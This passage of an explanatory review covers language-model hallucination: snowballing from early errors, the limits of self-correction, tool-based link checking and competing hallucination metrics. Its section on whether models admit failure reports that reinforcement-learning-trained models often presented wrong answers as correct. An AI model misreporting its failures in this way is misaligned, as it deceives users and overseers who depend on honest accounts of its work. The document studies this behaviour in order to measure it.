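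The evidence of influence on the output is weaker for signals about whether a particular answer is right. In Simhi's experiments, steering corrected some errors on facts the models had shown they could recall, so this kind of activity has some influence. Orgad's probes selected better answers than the model did by itself, which suggests that the network contained useful information that it mostly did not use.

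Training can connect such a signal to abstention if the signal is clear enough. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had previously answered wrongly and to keep their correct answers. The models learned to refuse 82% of the time when the error was not based on an association, but only 33% of the time when it was. Obeso and colleagues did not train the model to abstain, but stopped an answer when a probe's score rose too high. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got less than 30% of those right. Stopping answers made the remaining ones more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

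## How an early mistake shapes the rest of an answer

A model can't erase a word it has already written, so when it gives an answer first, that answer affects the explanation that follows. This effect is called commitment, and researchers call it snowballing when an early error leads to more errors.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give the standard example in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It answered "No" and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said it is not.

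Testing whether a number is prime takes several steps, such as trying one divisor after another. GPT-4 answered before doing any of them, so it had to find the answer within the computation for a single token. After writing "No", it could either contradict itself or name factors that don't exist. A false factorization would be an unlikely reply to the question alone, but it is a natural continuation of "No, 9677 is not prime. It can be factored into".

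A model can begin to commit to an answer with a token that is only part of a word. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Tokens that could begin a correct answer, such as "Saint" and "St", had a combined probability of about 0.5, but the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.31. Greedy decoding therefore chose "Mos", and the answer was wrong.

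In the nine chat-style models they tested, 16% to 47% of wrong short answers came when the possible first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. This is limited evidence that the models knew the right answers, because in about 80% of these cases the model began with a suitable token and then continued incorrectly, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Many names begin with "Adam", so a high probability for that token doesn't show that the model knew the answer was Smith. Cases like "Mos" made up only 3% to 10% of all the errors.

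### The snowballing study

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks:

- **Primes:** whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The answer was always yes.
- **Senators:** whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. The answer was always no.
- **Flights:** whether a traveler can get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights. The answer was always no.

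A model that gave the wrong answer could support it only with a false claim, such as a factor, a senator or a flight that didn't exist. ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. After each wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues opened a new conversation and asked the same model about its supporting claim. They added Llama 2 70B in the version published in 2024. Each table cell gives the share of questions the model got wrong, then the share of those errors in which it rejected its false claim when asked separately.

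| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68%, 37% | 75%, 93% | 50%, 87% |
| Senators | 31%, 64% | 87%, 74% | 53%, 97% |
| Flights | 82%, 97% | 88%, 94% | 97%, 97% |

The paper reports average rejection rates of 67% for ChatGPT, 87% for GPT-4 and 94% for Llama 2. The ChatGPT average contains a small mistake, because the paper gives its rate for senators as 68.6%, but the counts printed beside it (98 out of 153) make 64.1%. If the counts are right, ChatGPT's average is 66%.

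A larger problem is that the numbers in the first task were all prime, so "No" was always the right answer when a model was asked whether a factor it had given divided the number. A model biased toward "No" would wrongly deny that the number was prime and then correctly reject the factor, without doing the arithmetic for either answer. When the team repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong and rejected its own factors 97% of the time, which is consistent with such a bias. This bias can't explain the results of the other two tasks, where the models' first mistake was to say "Yes".

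Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, to get the models to work through the problem before answering, cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%, though Llama 2's stayed at 67%. The instruction worked less well when each question combined three problems, such as three numbers to test, with GPT-4 getting 57% wrong and ChatGPT 60%. The researchers found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

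### Replacing the first wrong fact

These results suggest that a model may have the correct information but fail to give it because of how its answer began. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested this explanation by changing the first wrong fact in an answer and letting the model continue.

The researchers put 200 SimpleQA questions to three newer models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They kept the 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. One question asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut the answer off at the name, replaced it once with the right name, Ichisuke Fujioka, and once with a different wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka, and had the model continue each time. They also asked each question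 again by itself.

Replacing the early mistake with the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, excluding five cases in which the model refused to continue. But replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. Among the 97 answers where the model continued from both replacements, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample is also too small to rule out a small advantage for the correct fact.

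For most of these questions, the models seem to have lacked the right answer from the start, so the first word had nothing to suppress. When asked the question by itself, they were right on only 2 of the 111 items. The right fact also helped no more than another falsehood, though it should have helped more if the early error had been suppressing an answer the models could otherwise have given.

The figure of 2 out of 111 may be somewhat too low. The sample contains only questions the models had already got wrong, and the researchers tried just one new wording, while other studies have recovered facts by trying many. But SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for most of these errors.

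It is less clear why any replacement halved the later errors. Sadi and colleagues leave two possibilities open. A new name may interrupt a chain of details that the old one supported, or some of the later errors may be separate inventions that appear less often after a different opening. The sample also included only answers in which the model had already built on its mistake, so almost any change to the text would probably have lowered the error rate. The fall from 92.5% to 48.1% therefore overstates how much the original wrong fact contributed to the later errors.

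### Computable answers and rare facts

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they gave the models different tasks. Zhang's team asked them to check a false supporting claim, which takes only a "No", while Sadi's team asked them to produce the missing fact, which is much harder. A model might well reject the claim that its engineer worked for a certain company and still be unable to name Fujioka. Sadi's team did not ask the models to check their later claims one by one, so some of the snowballing that Zhang's team found could have occurred in Sadi's sample too.

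The tasks also differ in how much a better start could help. A model can work out whether 9677 is prime, and the list of flights is in the prompt. In both cases the model has the information it needs, but the early verdict keeps it from using that information well. Further reasoning can't produce the name of an obscure engineer if the weights don't contain it. The senator questions fall in between because they depend on stored facts about fairly well-known people.

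The models' age probably matters too. The models in the snowballing study date from 2023 and usually gave a verdict in their first word, whereas many current models reason before they answer. Sadi and colleagues first tried questions they had written themselves, but these produced at most one usable error, so they switched to SimpleQA. Snowballing from an immediate "Yes" or "No" is therefore best seen as a well-documented fault of older chatbots that can return when a model answers without reasoning first.

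### Errors in longer answers

An answer of several paragraphs gives a mistake more text to affect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long factual answers with thinking off, then used Claude with web search to check each claim. The measure of snowballing compares the chance of an unsupported claim (U) after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one (S):

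RR = P(U | U) / P(U | S)

This ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion weights. In the larger model's answers, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% for claims that followed an unsupported one. The pattern also held within answers that mixed both kinds of claim, so differences in difficulty between topics don't fully explain it. Obscure details could still cluster within an answer and produce part of the pattern.

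To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti had a stronger model calculate its own probability for each of the first model's candidate tokens. Where the two models' probabilities differed sharply, a program lowered the probability of tokens with unusual levels of disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This shows that changing a few words can prevent many later errors. But the stronger model determined which words to discourage, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge.

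The paper's title is too pessimistic about large models. On one set of questions, the largest Qwen3 model's error rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to roughly 72%. The largest model had the greater relative increase (153%, compared with 14%) but was still far more accurate throughout.

### Falsehoods planted in the context

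A model's earlier words are part of its context, so commitment may be part of a wider tendency to follow whatever the context contains. Sadi and colleagues' other study compared two network designs, using five pairs of small models, one of each design, trained on the same data. Most language models use attention, which lets them draw directly on any earlier token. State-space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text. The researchers planted false statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in lists of true ones and then asked the models about them.

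In the largest pair, the attention model repeated the planted falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the state-space model in 566. In the next-largest pair, the figures were 648 and 186. The gap remained for facts that both models knew. Without planted text, the two largest models each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly.

The design therefore affects how closely a model follows its context, but the experiment is weaker evidence that attention causes hallucination. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text, so the faithful reply was "Sydney", not "Canberra". The planted statements also came from the researchers, not from the models' own earlier writing.

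### Recovering within one answer

Models tend to commit to an early mistake, but they sometimes correct it. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models begin solving mathematics problems and stopped each after 100 tokens. Another model inserted one error into this opening, and the original model then continued as if it had written the whole text. The table shows the share of problems solved without and with the inserted error.

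| Model | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% → 66% | 86% → 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% → 43% | 75% → 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% → 42% | 85% → 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% → 12% | 58% → 25% |
| Command R7B | 88% → 11% | 59% → 18% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% → 9% | 45% → 14% |

R1 and QwQ, which had special training in reasoning, recovered best on the school problems. Llama and Qwen 2.5 had no such training and still recovered in over 40% of cases. In one problem, a groomer offers a 30% discount on a $100 service, and the inserted error changed the discount to 50%. Qwen 2.5 calculated a price of $50, then wrote that the discount in the problem was 30% and corrected the price to $70.

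Many of the errors contradicted the problem, which was still in the context, so the model could find them by rereading. By contrast, an invented name in an answer about arc lamps contradicts nothing in the prompt. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted errors may also have been easier to notice than a model's own.

Thinking lets a model try divisors, abandon a mistake and settle on a verdict before it writes its answer. Thinking may also weaken the influence of earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total over many turns. The researchers then put wrong answers into the conversation history. Models without thinking, even very large ones, made more new mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Qwen3 models with thinking on did not,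 perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers.

But a model can also build on errors in its own thinking. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted passages of wrong or irrelevant reasoning into the thinking of smaller models trained on R1's output. The models could usually identify an irrelevant passage when asked, but they tended to continue it when it appeared in their own thinking. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect reasoning helped considerably, but the models still did worse than when they reasoned without an inserted passage.

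Thinking also doesn't ensure that the model has the fact it needs, although it can help with recall. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.6-27B thought before every answer, but in all 19 of its answers in the main comparison, it followed a wrong fact with at least one more error.

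## When a second attempt corrects the first

To correct a mistake when asked to check its answer, a model would normally have to notice that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. But it can recognize that a name is wrong without being able to supply the right one, or solve a problem correctly on a second attempt without noticing its original mistake.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

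Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately on three older models. Each model answered 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li then asked each model whether each of its own wrong answers was correct. In other prompts, the model tried to correct the answer, either unaided or with a hint about which step was wrong. The model generated the hints itself, so they could be mistaken.

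| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Corrected unaided | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it probably fixed many by solving the problem again. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected more answers with the hints (eight) than without them (five).

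Li also concludes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. That conclusion rests on DeepSeek's 30 errors, which are too few for a reliable comparison. The study also tested only wrong answers, which is a bigger limitation. GPT-3.5 may have flagged 82% of its errors because it tended to call any solution wrong, and the results don't show how many right answers the same prompts would have turned into wrong ones.

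In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) gave four models the location of their errors instead of asking them to find it. A separate model checked the explanations the four gave for their answers to clinical questions and flagged false or unsupported claims. Each model then saw its flagged claims and rewrote its explanation. On medical exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of its claims that contradicted the reference material from 4.2% to 2.0%. Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve, even though the prompt for these questions also included the reference text that the checker had compared with each flagged claim. The models removed most of the internal contradictions they were shown but introduced about as many new ones.

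Researchers had already found that older models had trouble noticing their errors. In 2023, Jie Huang and others found that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy could fall when they tried. In 2024, Gladys Tyen and others reported that models struggled to find reasoning errors but could often repair them once told where they were. In a survey that same year, Ryo Kamoi and others concluded that self-correction works mainly when reliable outside feedback is available. They also criticized earlier studies for impractical methods and unfair comparisons.

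### Fixed and spoiled answers

A review can change right answers as well as wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of those that the review spoils, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

With a = 0.80, h = 0.05 and c = 0.15, the new accuracy is 0.76 + 0.03, or 0.79. Out of 100 answers, the review fixes three and spoils four. The model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with four times as many right answers. Accuracy rises only if

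c/h > a/(1 − a)

If a model is right half the time, *c* only has to be larger than *h*, but if it is right 95% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times as large as *h*.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a slightly different form of the same formula and applies it to 29 open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because 89% of its first answers were right. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ and for 10 of the 28 tested on GSM8K.

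The wording of the request for a second attempt also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models, keeping the first answers to BoolQ questions the same. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the model to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested five non-thinking models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on the text-only problems in *MatSciBench*, a set of college problems in materials science. The models answered each problem, looked for faults in their answer and then revised it. The revisions corrected 233 wrong answers and spoiled 342 right ones. About two-thirds of the first answers were right, so the models corrected roughly 14% of their wrong answers and spoiled roughly 10% of their right ones. At that starting accuracy, the share of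 wrong answers corrected (*c*) would have had to be about twice the share of right answers spoiled (*h*) for the revisions to break even.

In 70% of the answers that changed from right to wrong, the model had identified a nonexistent problem in a correct solution and then changed the solution. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model repeated the same answer 56% of the time.

One way to limit the damage is to revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained simple classifiers to choose these answers using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision gave no improvement. Zhang calls these results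 exploratory because the records do not establish that all the test questions were kept separate from training.

### Whether checking is easier than answering

The usual argument for having a model review its own answer is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This argument holds only if checking is easier for the question at hand, the model judges its own answers well, and it can use a correct judgment to produce a better answer.

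For many problems in mathematics and computing, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Finding out whether 9677 is prime takes many divisions, but a single multiplication shows that 13 × 745 is not 9677. A programmer can run code against tests, and a mathematician can check a proof one step at a time. SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true, is an extreme case. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula.

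Stav and colleagues compared SAT with multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives *h* and *c* calculated from their results.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 0% | 74% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 79% | 0.5% | 68% | 93% |
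| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11% | 77% | 12% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 14% | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34% | 27% | 16% | 35% |

On SAT, the models fixed most of their errors and kept almost all of their right answers. On HLE, Claude and DeepSeek abandoned most of their right answers, which suggests that they were largely replacing one guess with another. Their accuracy rose anyway because they had so few right answers to lose. The models wrote a separate critique only on HLE, but that difference in procedure is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the tests.

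Checking an isolated fact has no shortcut like the one for SAT. To check that Ines Dahl designed a lighthouse, a model without search needs some trace of that fact, just as it did to name her. It may still recognize a fact that it cannot produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and tested them during training. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to answer more than their ability to check.

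This advantage depends on how much of the model's training text covers a fact. The model can neither answer nor check when there is too little text, but it can do both when there is enough. Basketball scores from 2013 fall in between. GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time when asked for the score of a game. When shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

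If GPT-5.4 could review its own scores equally well, then out of 100 answers it would keep 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones, and reject 10 right ones and 44 wrong ones. If it abstained whenever it rejected a score, 87% of its remaining answers would be right. If it had to give a new score instead, it would need to get at least 10 of the 54 rejected cases right to match its original accuracy. For isolated facts, checking may be more useful for deciding when to abstain than for finding the right answer.

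However, the false scores in this experiment came from the researchers. A model may find its own wrong answers harder to reject, because it already found them plausible. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with medical questions about images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without knowing who had written them. The paper reports that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

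When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true. Such a model would not catch an outdated answer if asked to check it.

Checking works better on proofs than on facts, but models still miss errors in proofs. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models' average accuracy on valid and invalid proofs ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, and changing the prompt could lower it considerably. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many when it checked proofs. Of the invalid proofs it missed, 66% contained reasoning errors.

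Checks by a different model can help. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) covers research problems in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its votes were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so counting them could do little to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. Critiques by other models separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

### Errors in a model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The measure is

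blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of those in its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, so they often failed to correct errors in their own text that they had the knowledge to correct. Models with such training showed little or no blind spot.

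Tsui traces the difference to training examples. Ordinary sample answers contain almost no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "but", while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% on average. Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,300 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

The two versions differ in where the model starts writing as well as in who made the error. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but after an error in its own text it continues a reply that already looks finished, and the most natural continuation may be to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects. The version with the model's own error resembles recovery within one answer more than a review, because a user's request for review also starts a new reply.

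Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or made the same mistake again. Changing who appears to have written the answer seems to help much less with natural errors than the 64.5% suggests.

### Reviews by the strongest models

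Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) covers 13 more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Engineers use simulators to predict which design for a computer system will work best. *SIRIS* introduced a fault into a simulator and asked each model to choose among four designs. In half of the 58 problems, the faulty simulator still recommended the best design, and in the other half it recommended a worse one. A model that always trusted or always rejected the recommendation would therefore do badly.

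After making its choice, each model received a second message with instructions to review that choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. Each model worked through the problems three times, giving 174 answers per model. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong answers and changed 10 correct ones to wrong, which raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but got 15 others wrong that had been right, so it gained only 1 point. GPT-6 Astra was already much more accurate than most of the others, and it improved mainly by returning to good recommendations that it had wrongly rejected.

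The models could open the simulator's code at any time, but some did so only when asked to review. GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty code in 4% of its first attempts and in 80% of conversations overall. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from reading evidence it had skipped, not from reconsidering what it had read. A review that prompts a model to look at the evidence is still useful. When the researchers asked the models to read the code before answering, the models noticed the fault more often but did not consistently choose better designs.

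Here too, noticing a fault did not always lead to a correct repair. Across the models, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the fault still chose the wrong design. Even GPT-6 Astra, which identified it in nearly every response, sometimes rejected a recommendation that the fault had not affected.

### Checking with a tool

A tool can detect and locate a model's errors using information the model lacks. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied this with web links, which models often cite as sources. Their program, urlhealth, requests each page. If the page is missing, it looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If it finds one, the page probably existed once. Otherwise, the model probably invented the link.

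Three models answered 435 expert questions and could run the program on their own links, then replace or remove any that failed. The share of dead links fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A separate breakdown in the paper lists 1.8% of links from GPT-5.1 and 0.5% from Gemini as likely invented, which does not match these totals. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but all are low. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. When the team opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that restricted access.

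GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the team's larger study without it, so some of the improvement may come from citing less. The tool also doesn't check whether the page behind a working link supports the claim.

The model still has to act on the tool's output. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the tool but kept proposing flagged links, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live.

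### What a successful correction shows

When a user says "That is wrong", the remark gives the model information that can help it find the right answer, so a correct second attempt doesn't show that the model knew the answer all along. In the invented lighthouse example, Robert Stevenson had a probability of 0.5 and Ines Dahl 0.1. If the model rules out Robert Stevenson and keeps the other probabilities in proportion, Dahl's probability doubles to 0.2, although the model has learned nothing about Dahl.

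To control for this, a researcher can also say "That is wrong" after correct answers and count how often the model abandons them. A model that changes its answer in both cases is following the user rather than detecting errors. A neutral request to check, made after every answer, reveals less about whether the answer was correct. It may still suggest doubt, so the researcher should report how many correct answers become wrong after the request.

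A second attempt can also correct the first by chance. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two independent attempts are as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.4, sampling again would correct 24 answers in 100 and make 24 others wrong. A study that looked only at the 60 wrong first answers would report a correction rate of 40%, even though accuracy had not changed.

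By this standard, GPT-5.6 Terra's 17 fixed and 15 spoiled answers look much like the result of sampling again. Resampling explains GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 fixed and 10 spoiled answers less well. The reviews in *MatSciBench* did worse than new samples would have done on average.

The most direct control is to compare the review with a fresh attempt that uses the same amount of computation. Hwang and colleagues note that they did not run this control, so their results cannot show whether a review is better than other ways of using the extra computation. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) includes a related control. The study relabeled a model's earlier text so that it appeared to come from another source, and Qwen 72B then corrected far more errors in it. To test whether this was luck, the study also sampled five more times with the original label. The model corrected 16.0% of the errors in those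 samples, about the same as the 16.7% in the original run, while relabeling raised the rate by 54 percentage points. The test covered only 30 problems, but luck could not produce so large a difference.

When a model reviews its first answer, that answer is still in the conversation, so any change could come from the instruction to check, the earlier text, or both. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests separating the two by giving the model the original question and the instruction to check together in a new conversation. If the model does equally well there, it did not need to see its first answer.

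Some corrections are only changes of format. A grading program may fail to find the final answer in a long or unfinished reply and mark it wrong, then find the same answer in the revision. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore splits a change in accuracy into a part due to the answers themselves and a part due to how many the program could read. Format may have affected one of the largest gains in Zhang's study, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. The first score is surprisingly low for that model on school mathematics.

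### Whether a model admits failure

People are more likely to ask for a second attempt if the model tells them the first one failed. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how reinforcement learning affects whether models do this. In their main task, a model gets four numbers and a target, and must reach the target with a calculation that uses each number once. The model could in principle recognize every failure by checking the arithmetic.

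The team started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to report failures. It then trained the model 20 separate times with a reward for solving the problem and none for honest reporting. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the problems and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. When they didn't admit a failure, they either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as right. They presented a wrong answer as right in 9% to 28% of failures.

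Reinforcement learning did not consistently teach the models to hide their failures. On average, the trained models admitted them 63% of the time, close to the original model's 68%, and half of the runs ended above that level. The reward barely constrained this behavior, so small chance differences in training could raise or lower the admission rate. When the team restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random draws, the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

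The rate also varied for larger models. By a conservative count, it ranged from 6% to 63% across eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was prompted to report failures. The larger models' success at the task also varied more, so the contrast is less clear. All these models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, whose training may also reward honest reporting directly.

The team reduced the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed answers. The penalty also lowered the share of problems that the smallest models solved. Developers who measure only that share would not notice if a new training run made a model less likely to report its failures.

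## Measuring hallucination rates on short questions

A developer who counts only right answers treats a wrong answer and an abstention as the same result. Hallucination rates are meant to separate the two, but testers calculate them in at least three ways. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A gets 57 right and 37 wrong and abstains on 6. Model B gets 45 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 53. With R for right answers, W for wrong ones and N for abstentions, the rates are:

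| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | W / (R + W + N) | 37% | 2% |
| Attempts | W / (R + W) | 39% | 4% |
| Misses | W / (W + N) | 86% | 4% |

A miss is any question the model did not answer correctly, whether it gave a wrong answer or abstained.

The share of all questions gives the chance that a model will answer a new question of this kind falsely. The share of attempts gives the chance that an answer already received is false. The share of misses measures how readily a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. This last rate is the easiest to misread, because it can be mistaken for the share of answers that are false. Model A's rate is 86%, although 61% of its answers are right.

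### Four tests

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in late 2024. The benchmark has 4,326 questions on subjects from science to television, each with one short answer that two people reached independently. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% at the time of release.

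Google researchers found that some of the expected answers in SimpleQA were wrong and that certain topics had too many questions. Their *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps 1,000 questions, some of them reworded, and gives the automatic grader better instructions. Models answer without tools. The smaller set is more accurate, but its scores are less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the original.

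OpenAI has reported results on PersonQA, its in-house set of questions about people, in the system cards it publishes about the testing of new models. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, o4-mini had 36% and 48%, and the older o1 had 47% and 16%. The card describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, which suggests that the hallucination rate is a share of attempts, but it doesn't state the denominator. So o1's 16% could mean that it answered 16 of every 100 questions wrongly or, if the rate is a share of attempts, about 9.

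The fourth test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools.

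The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the share of misses that are wrong answers. The test grades partly correct answers separately and counts them as misses but not as wrong answers, so they lower the rate just as abstentions do.

### Scores that subtract errors

Besides the rate, Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100. Wei and colleagues instead combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempts, using the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either figure is low. This F-score simplifies to

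F = 2R / (2R + 2W + N)

| Score, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57 | 45 |
| F-score | 59 | 61 |
| Net score | 20 | 43 |

Model A wins on accuracy, narrowly loses on the F-score and loses badly on the net score.

The F-score penalizes guessing less than the net score, which subtracts one point for each error. If a model replaces an abstention with an answer that has probability q of being right, the F-score's numerator rises by 2q on average and its denominator rises by 1. This raises the score whenever q is above F/2, so Model A would gain from any guess with more than a 29% chance of being right. Under the net score, the chance has to be above 50%.

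A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a net score of zero. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only four of the 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Artificial Analysis handles abstention differently in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. A model can earn up to 10 of the index's 100 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for avoiding hallucination, which is measured as 1 minus the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Model A would get 6.4 of these 15 points and model B 9.3. The program that always abstained would get 5.

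Deducting one point for a false answer makes sense only if false answers do as much harm as right answers do good. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics therefore let the penalty vary.

### Current models

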